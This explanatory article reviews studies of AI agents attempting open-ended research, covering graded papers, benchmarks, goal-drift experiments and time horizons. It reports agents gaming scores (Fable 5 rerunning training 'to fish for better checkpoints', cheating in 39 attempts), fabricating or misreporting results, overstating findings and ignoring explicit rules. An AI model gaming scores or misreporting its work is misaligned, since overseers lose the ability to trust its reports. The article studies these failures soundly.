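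People intervened three times during the runs, apart from routine help such as providing passwords. They patched a bug in OpenClaw that kept crashing the sessions. They extended the five-day deadline by a day because both agents had submitted lists of what they would do with more time, along with drafts that their own reviewer rated "Weak Reject". Finally, they asked the agents for clearer rewrites because the papers were almost unreadable.

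### Two rejections and some good engineering

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Africa called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Nguyen could not tell what mattered in the TabPFN paper. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

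The agents did all the engineering themselves. They repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete, formatted papers. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their coauthors for predictions. Of the eleven who answered a question about likely events, nine expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix, but none did. The coauthors predicted the research itself more accurately. Their median probability of a "weak accept" or better was 30%, and ten of the twelve expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't.

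Both graders were impressed by the literature reviews and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa was interested in one result from the Personas project. Training a model on narrow examples of harmful advice can make it behave badly in general, but the agent found that training on only the style of such advice didn't have this effect.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, meaning here the misrepresentation of results to get a better grade. Seven of the eleven coauthors had expected the agents to report results selectively. Instead, the agents began with attractive claims and withdrew those that the data didn't support. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time.

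### Personas: a plan for 42 hours of exploration that ended after five

In pilot runs, agents settled on an approach too early. The instructions for the main runs therefore didn't allow an agent to start writing its paper for the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough.

The Personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours. It ran a quick test of the first method, saw some positive results, and dropped the other two.

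The agent had hoped to show that the traits carried over to behaviour it hadn't trained. An early test found no such effect, so it gave up that claim and used much more computing power to show that the negative result also held for other models. Its reviewer scored the first draft 3 out of 10 and asked for stronger experiments, which the agent ran. One compared its method with a rival that changes a model's internal activity instead of its weights. With equal training budgets, the rival did well enough to overturn the paper's main claim. The agent used the extra day to test one new method for nine hours on three GPUs. That method also failed, and the agent reported the failure and stopped, having spent just over a third of its $3,000.

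Africa's review suggests that the early test may have been too weak to justify giving up the most ambitious claim. The agent wrote or generated its own small sets of training examples. Africa thought these were probably a large part of why the models never showed the harmful behaviour the agent was looking for, which is hard to produce even with good data. The agent also measured traits mainly by counting words typical of them, after training the models on text full of those words, so a model could score well by picking up the vocabulary without the trait.

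### TabPFN: six ideas rejected in 14 hours

The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. Instead of looking for a seventh, it concluded that using the model's internal workings could not improve any alarm, and started a paper arguing this.

Nguyen called this conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy, since the failure of a few signals doesn't show that every signal would fail. The agent was probably right to reject the signals it tried, though, because Nguyen knew from experience that they don't work. The paper also recommended an alarm based only on the model's predictions, which Nguyen recognised as a version of existing methods.

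The agent then revised the paper through ten rounds of AI review, and each round ended in a "Weak Reject". At one point, tests on a second model seemed to reverse the main finding, but the agent carefully checked the statistics and found an error. When it submitted the final draft, it had two hours and 59% of its $3,000 budget left.

### How a smaller test can stop answering the question

Both agents first ran small tests of their ideas, which is normal practice. But a small test often misses a real effect, so a negative result from one is weak evidence against the idea.

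Suppose a new alarm really is better than the old one. It scores 2 points higher on average, but the difference varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 4 points. The effect size d is then 2/4 = 0.5. The chance that a test on n datasets detects the improvement is approximately:

power ≈ Φ(d√n − 1.96)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x, and the 1.96 again sets a 5% risk of a false alarm. The last column of the table assumes that the researcher initially gives the idea a 50% chance of working.

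| Datasets | Chance of detecting the improvement | Chance that the idea works, after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 81% | 17% |
| 16 | 52% | 34% |
| 5 | 20% | 46% |

With 32 datasets, a negative result is a good reason to drop the idea. With five, it lowers the chance that the idea works only from 50% to 46%, so the researcher has learned almost nothing. (The formula is also too generous to very small samples, so the real test would be even weaker.)

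The problem gets worse when an agent tests several ideas. If six ideas all work and the agent tests each on five datasets, the chance that all six tests come out negative is 0.8⁶, or 26%. With 32 datasets per idea, the chance is about 1 in 20,000.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that the agents also began with their most ambitious ideas. Each weak test therefore removed the best remaining idea, until only the least interesting were left.

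Replacing real data with artificial data can ruin a test of any size. The TabPFN agent mostly used changes in the data that it had created, though it added some real ones near the end. Its recommended alarm had an AUROC of 0.76 on the artificial changes but only 0.60 on the real ones. AUROC is the probability that the alarm gives a harmful change a higher score than a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A thousand more artificial datasets would have made the 0.76 figure more precise, but wouldn't have shown how well the alarm worked on real changes. Similarly, more participants in the AI Village's survey couldn't have made up for the missing conditions.

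### Criticism that didn't change the plan

In both projects, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human graders later listed. Its feedback to the TabPFN agent included a warning that testing six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage", which was Nguyen's main objection. Its feedback to the Personas agent described the chosen traits as "the friendliest possible case".

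The agents mostly responded to criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which made the papers more accurate but left the underlying experiments weak. In a progress report that Kirgis and colleagues quote, Africa noted that each time the agent gave up a hypothesis, it moved on to a narrower and duller one. The serious criticisms were mixed into long lists of minor ones, and the agents seemed to give them all similar weight. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

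A subagent with no record of the failed attempts could have made a fresh start. The agents often used subagents for other work but rarely for this. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the agents could correct individual experiments but couldn't abandon a failing project and begin again. Some of them attribute this to a lack of creativity, while others think the agents got stuck on their first interpretation of the evidence.

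The reviewer reliably rejected the drafts, but it reviewed only bad papers. Nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good one, so its usefulness as a judge of research is uncertain.

### A rerun that ran out of money

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures. The new agent had the same time limit and budget. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

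Spread evenly over six days, the budget came to $500 a day. The Opus agents spent roughly $200 a day, and Sol spent nearly $1,500. Sol used most of its money trying out hypotheses and began testing one at a larger scale only when little was left. It then had a few hundred dollars for writing the paper, enough for only a couple of drafts.

The rerun also ended with underpowered experiments and no new contribution, though Sol found and used a dataset with real changes. The Opus agents left money unspent that could have bought more model time for designing and checking larger tests, while Sol ran out of money before it got to the larger tests.

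The scaffold explains part of this difference. If Sol stopped early, its scaffold had another copy of the model review the draft, then restarted Sol with the review. The Opus agents could declare that they had finished, and one did so seven hours before its deadline, shortly after another rejection. A scaffold like Sol's can prevent an early stop, but it can't make the agent save money for the experiments that matter most.

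### Forgotten rules and drifting goals

The agents also broke explicit rules. Both exceeded the length limits for the paper and abstract and ignored rules about how long to explore. Each had one $60 review available from the strongest outside tool, and one agent never used it. Kirgis and colleagues call this instruction drift and attribute it to agents losing track of instructions as their context grows and the scaffold compacts it.

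Compaction can have this effect. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test with 20 project constraints, such as a client's veto of a particular database, scattered through an 88-turn conversation. Of these constraints, 91% survived one summary, 62% survived two, and 46% survived three. The model didn't detect the loss and carried on with default choices. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, suggests that this happens because a summary keeps what seems relevant to the current work, and some constraints don't come up again until the agent breaks them.

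But forgetting probably doesn't fully explain the CRUX runs, because the Personas agent gave up its exploration plan after only five hours. An agent may remember a rule and still give it little weight once it has a result to write up.

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, studied a related problem, goal drift, in controlled experiments. Four models each managed a simulated stock portfolio. Each model's instructions set a goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, while emails and news articles pushed it toward a conflicting goal, such as profit.

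The main score compares an agent's purchases under pressure with those it makes without pressure. If it puts 80% of its budget into stocks that fit its goal without pressure, but only 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. When the goal was profit and the instructions simply stated it, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agents that this was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift.

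In a harder version, the agents pursued a temporary goal and then had to return to the original one, as a researcher might build a tool and then return to the question it was for. Three of the four models drifted substantially, and they drifted more the longer the temporary phase lasted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks, even after 64 steps. The agents were generally better at buying the right stocks than at selling the wrong ones they already held.

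Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main problem. When they replaced the agent's own earlier turns with random strings, drift rose with the number of such turns. This suggests that agents tend to continue whatever pattern they see in their record, though most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

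Newer models do much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 steps in GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other models. They then asked each model to take over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, and gave it that agent's record. Many continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. After a long temporary phase, several models put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones, even though they correctly identified the goal.

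Somewhat similarly, the CRUX agents kept adding good work to a project they should have abandoned. This is only an analogy, because a portfolio with two opposing goals is much simpler than a research project. But the takeover result is a reason for caution when asking a strong agent to finish a weaker agent's project. The new agent may do better if it gets the original question and the data before it sees the old agent's log.

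Unclear instructions can also cause behavior that looks like drift. GPT-5-mini did not fully follow its goal until Menon and colleagues stated explicitly that the budget included the stocks it already held.

### Objections to the CRUX study

The study covers only two papers and five runs, including two pilots, so it can't show how often agents fail. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this but say the same failures appeared in every run, which makes them unlikely to be accidents. However, both questions came from machine learning and required a new idea, so an agent might do much better on a routine extension of earlier work.

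The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the CRUX study. Africa noted outside the formal review that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which shows how hard it is for graders to set aside their own approach. The specific criticisms are more convincing than the scores, partly because the agents' own reviewer made many of the same ones. Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews and much of the other material, but were withholding the TabPFN agent's paper and detailed logs until the original paper became public.

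OpenClaw's bug is a more serious problem for the claim about forgotten rules. It forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost context each time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the run with more restarts showed the same failures and didn't produce a worse paper. The graders did give that paper a lower score, though two runs are too few to show that the restarts mattered. The rerun in Codex is stronger evidence, since it produced most of the same failures without OpenClaw.

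The task also required a paper and gave the agents no option to report that they had found nothing worth publishing. This may have pushed the TabPFN agent toward its sweeping negative claim. Kirgis and colleagues accept this but argue that a human researcher would have changed direction while there was still time. But they didn't test humans under the same conditions, and the original authors had months. Many good researchers would probably also fail to write an acceptable paper in six days. The rejections are therefore less informative than the agents' decisions along the way, such as ending a 42-hour exploration after five hours.

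Finally, several core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they chose the questions and interpreted the logs. They disclosed this, recruited coauthors with other views and collected predictions in advance. The team's essay about the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, calls the findings tentative and says the team wants people who disagree with it to help run future evaluations.

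### Evidence from newer models

Kirgis and colleagues planned to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. CRUX doesn't appear to have published the results by early December 2026.

Findings about language models go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited ones and found that 44% no longer held and another 34% had weakened considerably. Most of the findings that no longer held described simple failures of ability, such as miscounting letters. Findings about models' preferences and judgment were more likely to last. The CRUX agents' main failures were in judgment, so they may last longer than a typical weakness, but none of the 50 findings came from a project lasting several days.

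Newer models may plan better studies. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models' study designs are better than those in a leading political scientist's published work, though their research questions are mostly no better. Newer agents can also use extra money well when a task has a score. *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) describes FrontierML, a benchmark in which agents get $10, $50 or $200 to build a model for a set task. The stronger agents reliably built better models with more money. A score lets an agent check whether its last expense helped, and the CRUX agents had no feedback that clear.

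The closest test to CRUX on newer models comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a better way of training a model. Epoch AI compared their results with SDPO, a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that lucky results would raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The CRUX agents had reported their negative results honestly, but they had no score to raise.

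Epoch AI also tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several experiments with negative results. The method was known to work, so the fault lay in the agent's implementation or its tests, and the agent gave up without finding out which.

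## Running the experiments: failures recorded in research benchmarks

An agent can start with a good idea and still go wrong when it runs the experiments, as Fable 5.1 did with SDPO. Several research groups have given agents working code, data and a goal, then read the agents' logs.

### One success in 15 runs

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) contains five tasks built from papers that major AI conferences singled out in 2025. Each task includes the paper's data, its scoring scripts and the older methods it was compared with, but not the paper's own method. The agent has to invent a method that outperforms the older ones. The tasks are divided into 39 sub-tasks, mostly different datasets or settings, and each task has one main sub-task. Agents can score their work at any time and can use the web, except for 160 blocked addresses connected with the papers.

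The main agent ran on GPT-5 and attempted each task three times. Each run had 12 hours, one GPU and $10 for model calls. The agent got a valid result on the main sub-task in 12 of the 15 runs, but beat the best older method in only one. On average it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks.

In the successful run, the task was to explain which parts of a time series led a model to its prediction. The agent beat the published solution on one measure (0.589 to 0.463) and fell short on the other (0.525 to 0.602), an average improvement of about 7%. It used a different method from the paper's. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that in this run the agent kept track of its results, made targeted changes and recovered from errors without repeating work.

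Some of the other runs look better than they were. In continual learning, where a model has to learn new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent's best run reached 80.4% accuracy, over 90% of the published solution's 88.0%. But the agent would have done better by running the best older method, which was in its starting files and reaches 86.8%.

The researchers also tested Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, giving each agent 24 hours and $20 per task. With failed tasks counted as zero, Claude Code averaged 24% of the published scores and Codex 62%, compared with 39% for the GPT-5 agent. Neither Claude Code nor Codex matched a published solution on any task.

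### Waiting for dead jobs and killing live ones

The agents lost a lot of time waiting for experiments that had stopped. In one continual-learning run, Claude Code started a training job that crashed. The log file stopped growing at 12:57 pm, and between 8:46 and 10:13 that evening, Claude Code checked it at least six times and found the same size and timestamp. It wrote, "The log file timestamp is stuck at 12:57." But memory use had gone up, so it assumed that the output was delayed and kept waiting. Garikaparthi and colleagues explain that agents check whether a process exists or a GPU is busy, which can be true of a stuck job, rather than whether the work has advanced.

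An agent in another benchmark, *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), made the opposite mistake. The benchmark has 20 tasks based on published research on language models. Its software is also called ResearchGym but is a separate project. Agents could use servers with eight GPUs each and had up to 36 hours for a task. A score of about 0 matches the baseline, and 80 matches the reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 24, GPT-5 and GLM-4.5 about 12, and Kimi K2 about 5.

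In one run, an agent with 21 hours left was training a model, which takes about 10 hours. It decided the training was too slow for its "limited time", killed it and looked for a simpler approach. Had it let the training finish, it would still have had about 11 hours.

GPT-5 had a different problem with waiting. Once training began, it went into a rapid loop of actions that ended its run early. Sonnet 4 waited while its models trained, which partly explains its higher scores on tasks that involved designing a training method.

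### Settling early, overconfidence and parallel jobs

In *ResearchGym*, impatience mainly means settling on the first approach that runs. The paper examined more than 20 continual-learning runs and found that the agents used the same method each time under different names, adding small trainable modules to the model and penalising changes to weights that had mattered for earlier categories. In another task, the published solution required collecting thousands of documents on materials science and training a model on them. The agents always wrote text-matching rules instead, which are much quicker to try.

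An agent working on simulated robots was overconfident. It had a hint describing the published idea, which was to train a generative model to produce extra practice data. Its plan followed the hint closely, but the store for generated data was empty at every checkpoint, so the method never took effect. The agent still wrote "Returns should improve substantially" when its scores were near zero. Later it wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the older method.

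When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the GPT-5 agent a tool for running several jobs at once, its average fell from 39% of the published scores to 13%. In one run, it started three training jobs, mistook their empty logs for a sign of failure, cancelled all three after 52 minutes, and scored zero.

An *InnovatorBench* agent started a program that used one GPU to generate text from a model, then forgot it was running. Fifty-five steps later, the agent started a training job that needed all the GPUs on the same machine, and the training job ran out of memory.

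### Whether more time or a better idea helps

The GPT-5 agent's scores levelled off after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues resumed the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10, but the results did not improve. The agent spent much of the extra time on retries. Agents on *InnovatorBench* took over 11 hours to reach their best scores, partly because their training jobs were long. A larger budget is therefore more likely to help when the experiments need it than when the agent is repeating failed attempts.

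The researchers also tested whether the agent was failing because of bad ideas, by giving it a short description of the method they had removed. On the materials-science task, the agent reached 83% of the published score with this hint, up from 49% in its best run without it. On the other tasks, the agent did no better with the hint than in its best run without it. The researchers conclude that carrying out an idea is a bigger obstacle than finding one. The evidence is weak because each task had only one run with the hint, and the materials-science result suggests that a good idea can help when it is easy to implement.

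Hints had similarly mixed effects in *InnovatorBench*. Sonnet 4's average score fell from 24 to 14 when it received the reference solution as a hint. Its scores rose on tasks that involved designing a training objective but fell on data preparation tasks. Wu and colleagues found that on the data tasks the agent often made mistakes implementing the reference method and did better with simpler methods of its own.

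### Papers that don't match their experiments

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 papers across 13 areas of computer science. Their setup, ResearchArena, provides short guidelines and leaves nearly everything else to the agent. The researchers then compared each paper with its code and results. They judged none of the papers good enough for a leading conference.

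| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments planned per paper | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| Hours of work per paper | 13.0 | 6.8 | 4.1 |
| Papers whose results or settings don't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Underpowered papers | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers that depart from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

"Underpowered" is broader here than in statistics. It includes papers that use one small dataset, one model size or a single run where a fair test needs several. A paper departs from the plan if, for example, the agent never ran a baseline it had planned.

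Kimi Code planned the most experiments and spent the least time on them. It sometimes made up the missing results, including scores for baselines it had never run. Codex planned the fewest experiments and often called its papers pilot studies, so its reports were mostly accurate but its evidence was often limited. Telling other agents to plan less could likewise make their reports more accurate but their evidence more limited.

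To test whether the agents lacked computing power, Zhang and colleagues had Codex repeat the eight topics that needed a GPU, this time on Nvidia's much faster H100 hardware. The average review score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10. They conclude that the bottleneck is the agent's experimental design rather than computing power.

The test doesn't support so broad a conclusion. The researchers repeated the work only with Codex, which had planned the fewest experiments and so had the least use for a faster machine. All three agents also produced more underpowered papers on GPU topics than on topics that needed only CPUs, although the researchers attribute this to the wider scope of GPU research. The test does show that a faster machine won't improve the papers of an agent that keeps planning small studies.

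### Comparisons under unequal conditions

An agent can finish every planned experiment and still be unable to answer its research question. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which some agents run experiments and others check them. The paper lists the failures seen when the system was used in more than ten scientific fields, but does not count them.

In one of these failures, the agents tested different models with different numbers of trials and different ways of scaling the data, then compared the results as if the conditions had been equal. The checking agents didn't notice. Sun and colleagues think that a standard instruction written by a person can prevent this.

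Unequal effort alone can produce a false improvement. Suppose two methods are equally good, but an agent runs the new one five times and reports the best score, while running the old one only once. On average, the new method will appear better by about 1.16 times the standard deviation between runs.

On a *ResearchGym* task about matching images and text, Claude Code reported 79.0% for finding the right text for an image and 79.3% for finding the right image for a text, as if one method had achieved both. The scores came from two separate versions, and each scored only 0.1% in the other direction. The researchers rejected the result.

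An agent can also mistake the effects of a bug for normal behavior. In one Agon project, a search program's reward had the wrong sign, so the program pursued the worst option at every step. The system attributed the poor results to the search method's normal tendency to explore and never inspected the reward values.

### A year of experiments that can't be undone

Most of these mistakes wasted only hours, and the agent could try again. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) tests agents on simulated experiments that take half a year. An agent manages four greenhouse compartments for 365 days and chooses six settings for each crop, such as temperature, carbon dioxide and hours of artificial light. A crop takes 180 days, plus two for cleaning, and stopping it early destroys it. The agent doesn't know the plant variety or the building's properties, so it has to learn which settings work from its own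 crops. At the end it recommends one set of settings, which is used to grow six more simulated crops in weather the agent has not seen. Its score is the average profit per square metre from those six crops.

Three low-cost models each ran the greenhouse on 48 sites. Ding and Feng compared them with a Bayesian optimiser, a program that fits a statistical model to past results and chooses the next test based on expected improvement.

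| | Profit with its starting settings (€/m²) | Profit with its final settings (€/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimiser | 29.34 | 33.62 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 |

The optimiser had an advantage because it started from a standard grower's settings and used a statistical model tuned on other sites, while the language models had to guess their first settings. The worse start accounts for about 70% of the final gap for DeepSeek, but only about a quarter for GLM. In a pilot on eight sites, a plain optimiser without this prior knowledge finished €7.30 below the standard settings, so the knowledge probably mattered more than the type of program.

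The models almost always planted in two batches and waited for the first harvest before planting again, so they couldn't use measurements from growing crops to choose the next settings. This probably did little harm, because the optimiser staggered its planting and gained nothing from those measurements. Staggering can also reduce the number of crops, since a compartment that starts more than a day or so late has no time for a second one.

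With only two rounds of experiments, an agent has little chance to recover from a bad first guess, so a user should supply any settings already known to work. Ding and Feng suggest a next test in which the models are given the optimiser's starting point. Stronger models may do better, and the size of the gap depends on details of the simulation, such as how much heat passes through the side walls.

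### Signs that a run is going wrong

A supervisor can spot many of these failures before the final report. Early checks are especially valuable because new code often fails immediately. For example, Agon's agents would submit a job expected to take five hours and check it five hours later, even though a bug had stopped it after five seconds.

| Sign in the log | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| The job's output hasn't changed since the last check | The job has crashed or hung |
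| A count that should be growing stays at zero | The new method isn't running |
| The agent cancels a job that had time to finish | The agent hasn't compared the time needed with the time left |
| An older method scores far below its published result | The baseline is broken |
| The new and old methods have different settings or numbers of runs | The comparison is unfair |
| The agent replaces part of the method after an error | The experiment no longer tests the original idea |
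| The agent predicts success without a new measurement | The agent is assuming that its last change worked |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. Output can be delayed, for example, and cancelling a hopeless job saves money. The supervisor can ask for a figure that would settle the matter, such as the number of training steps completed in the last ten minutes.

### Failures that newer models still show

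*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 800 runs by eight newer combinations of model and scaffold, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each combination attempted each of 100 research tasks once. Another agent then checked the code, logs and reports for 45 types of failure. Its labels agreed well with human experts' labels on a sample of 50 runs.

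Crashes, numerical errors and other engineering faults made up only 7.9% of the failures. This fits Kirgis and colleagues' finding that the agents could do all the engineering in the six-day projects. Invented results have also become rare in the strongest models. The judge found them in 3 of 100 runs each for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, but in 36 for Qwen3.7-Max.

Other failures remain common. In 72% of runs, the code differed from the method in the report, and in 78% the agent overstated its findings or hid negative results. Most often, in 82.5% of runs, the agent found a serious flaw in its own work and reported the conclusion anyway. One agent reported that its simple model for forecasting a building's energy use beat a neural network by 22.4%. The neural network had barely learned anything, and the agent's own review called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but the agent neither retrained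 the network nor removed the claim from the abstract.

These percentages depend on an AI judge, and Fei and colleagues don't report how accurate it was for each type of failure. The percentages also include a run whether its flaw affected one claim or the whole study.

Agents still spend effort in the wrong place. One agent was scored on its average across six problems. It scored −12.1 on the worst problem and correctly identified this as the main thing lowering its average. After one failed attempt to fix it, the agent spent its remaining effort raising its score on another problem from 0.38 to 0.79, which improved the average by only 0.07.

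Stopping too early, tuning minor details and persisting with a failed approach together made up only about 3% of the recorded failures. None of the benchmarks in this section tested Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, so this figure doesn't show that newer models no longer stop too early. Sun and colleagues describe agents that drop an idea after one negative result without looking for a bug, and Fable 5.1 often stopped early in *AgentTime*.

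## Research tasks that agents complete: those with a score to improve

Agents do complete some research projects well, and in most of these they work to raise a number they can check after each attempt, such as accuracy on a test. A score isn't enough by itself, since the *ResearchGym* agents had one and rarely beat the older methods. But newer agents that could run many quick experiments have outperformed experienced researchers' ideas.

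### Ten alignment failures in small models

In the clearest case, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to find training methods that reduce unwanted behaviour in language models (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, August 2026). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which also produced the two rejected papers from the six-day projects. They worked on each of ten failures separately, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

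For each failure, four other agents first surveyed the literature. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, using this formula for each:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

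If the untrained model scores 0.4 and the trained one 0.7, the method has closed half of the gap to a perfect score. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks, so an agent can't score well by improving some benchmarks and neglecting another. A method that closes 0.5, 0.5 and 0 of the gap on three benchmarks gets 0 overall, although the ordinary average is 0.33.

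For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further tests kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the bad behaviour in almost every comparison when another model generated new conversations to provoke it.

The improvements may have weakened the models' other abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged them, but their check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. The reported methods lowered scores for following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in every case.

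For comparison, 28 researchers spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures. They all had at least a year's experience in AI safety and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%.

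The researchers, however, never saw any results, so they couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Picking the highest score is enough to inflate the agents' result. If 150 equally good methods each had a random measurement error of 2 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 5 points better than it was. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

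The study is better evidence of the agents' ability to search than of their originality. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, which came from an earlier paper. Starting from a researcher's idea made no difference to the agents' scores, in 30 runs with such an idea and 30 without.

Chen and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on a test of its behaviour. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

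An earlier Anthropic project gave nine agents a single scored problem, which was to train a model without correct answers and bring its performance as close as possible to that of a model trained with them. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

### The decisions that people had already made

In the study of alignment failures, people did most of the scoping. They chose the questions and the benchmarks, and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark. They excluded any pairing of a failure and a model if the untrained model scored above 0.9 on a benchmark, because there was too little left to improve, or below 0.05, because the model might lack the necessary ability. They also fixed the training time, the hardware and the stopping rule.

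Trehan and Chopra's agents had to make these decisions themselves for their planner project, and they chose an unsuitable game and a training run too long to complete.

Chen and colleagues also required an agent to describe its method before training and didn't let it change the description after seeing the result. Another model compared the description with the code and rejected the method if they differed. Such differences were common in the runs that Fei and colleagues studied.

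### What a score does for the agent

A score can preserve the goal when the agent forgets its earlier work. Chen and colleagues started every round in a fresh session, in which the agent reread the briefing, the leaderboard, and a file listing the methods it had tried and their scores. An agent that had forgotten why it chose a method could still see whether the method worked. In an open-ended project, compaction can remove the reason for the study altogether. A score doesn't preserve rules it doesn't measure, so Chen and colleagues had a monitor enforce those rules in every round.

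An agent can also tell from its score whether there is more to do. An agent that has closed 40% of a gap knows that 60% remains, and if another agent has closed 50%, it knows that improvement is possible. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from seeing one another's results on sycophancy, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though each version was run only once. The agents in the six-day projects had to judge from written reviews whether to improve a paper, start over or stop.

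Finally, the agent can use the score to test each change, so it doesn't have to predict which idea will work. Suppose only 5% of its ideas are good. Testing five independent ideas gives it a 23% chance of finding at least one good one, and testing 50 gives it a 92% chance. The *TASTE* results showed that models are poor at choosing between research proposals, but this matters much less when each proposal takes half an hour to test.

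The last advantage depends on experiments that take little time and compute. A single crashed job could set the *ResearchGym* agents back many hours. Epoch AI's agents fell far short of a published method even though they had a score to improve.

Agents can also cheat to improve a score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually, the agent reran the same method to try to get a luckier result. One rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported method.

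Some practical projects provide similar feedback without a score. Apple reviews apps before publishing them, so the CRUX agent that built an iPhone app could tell whether it had finished. The AI Village's agents got no such signal, because their survey form collected answers even though it lacked the experimental conditions.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence that agents can do long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is:

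p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks and 80% of the time on 6.75-hour ones.

Kinniment and colleagues report that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

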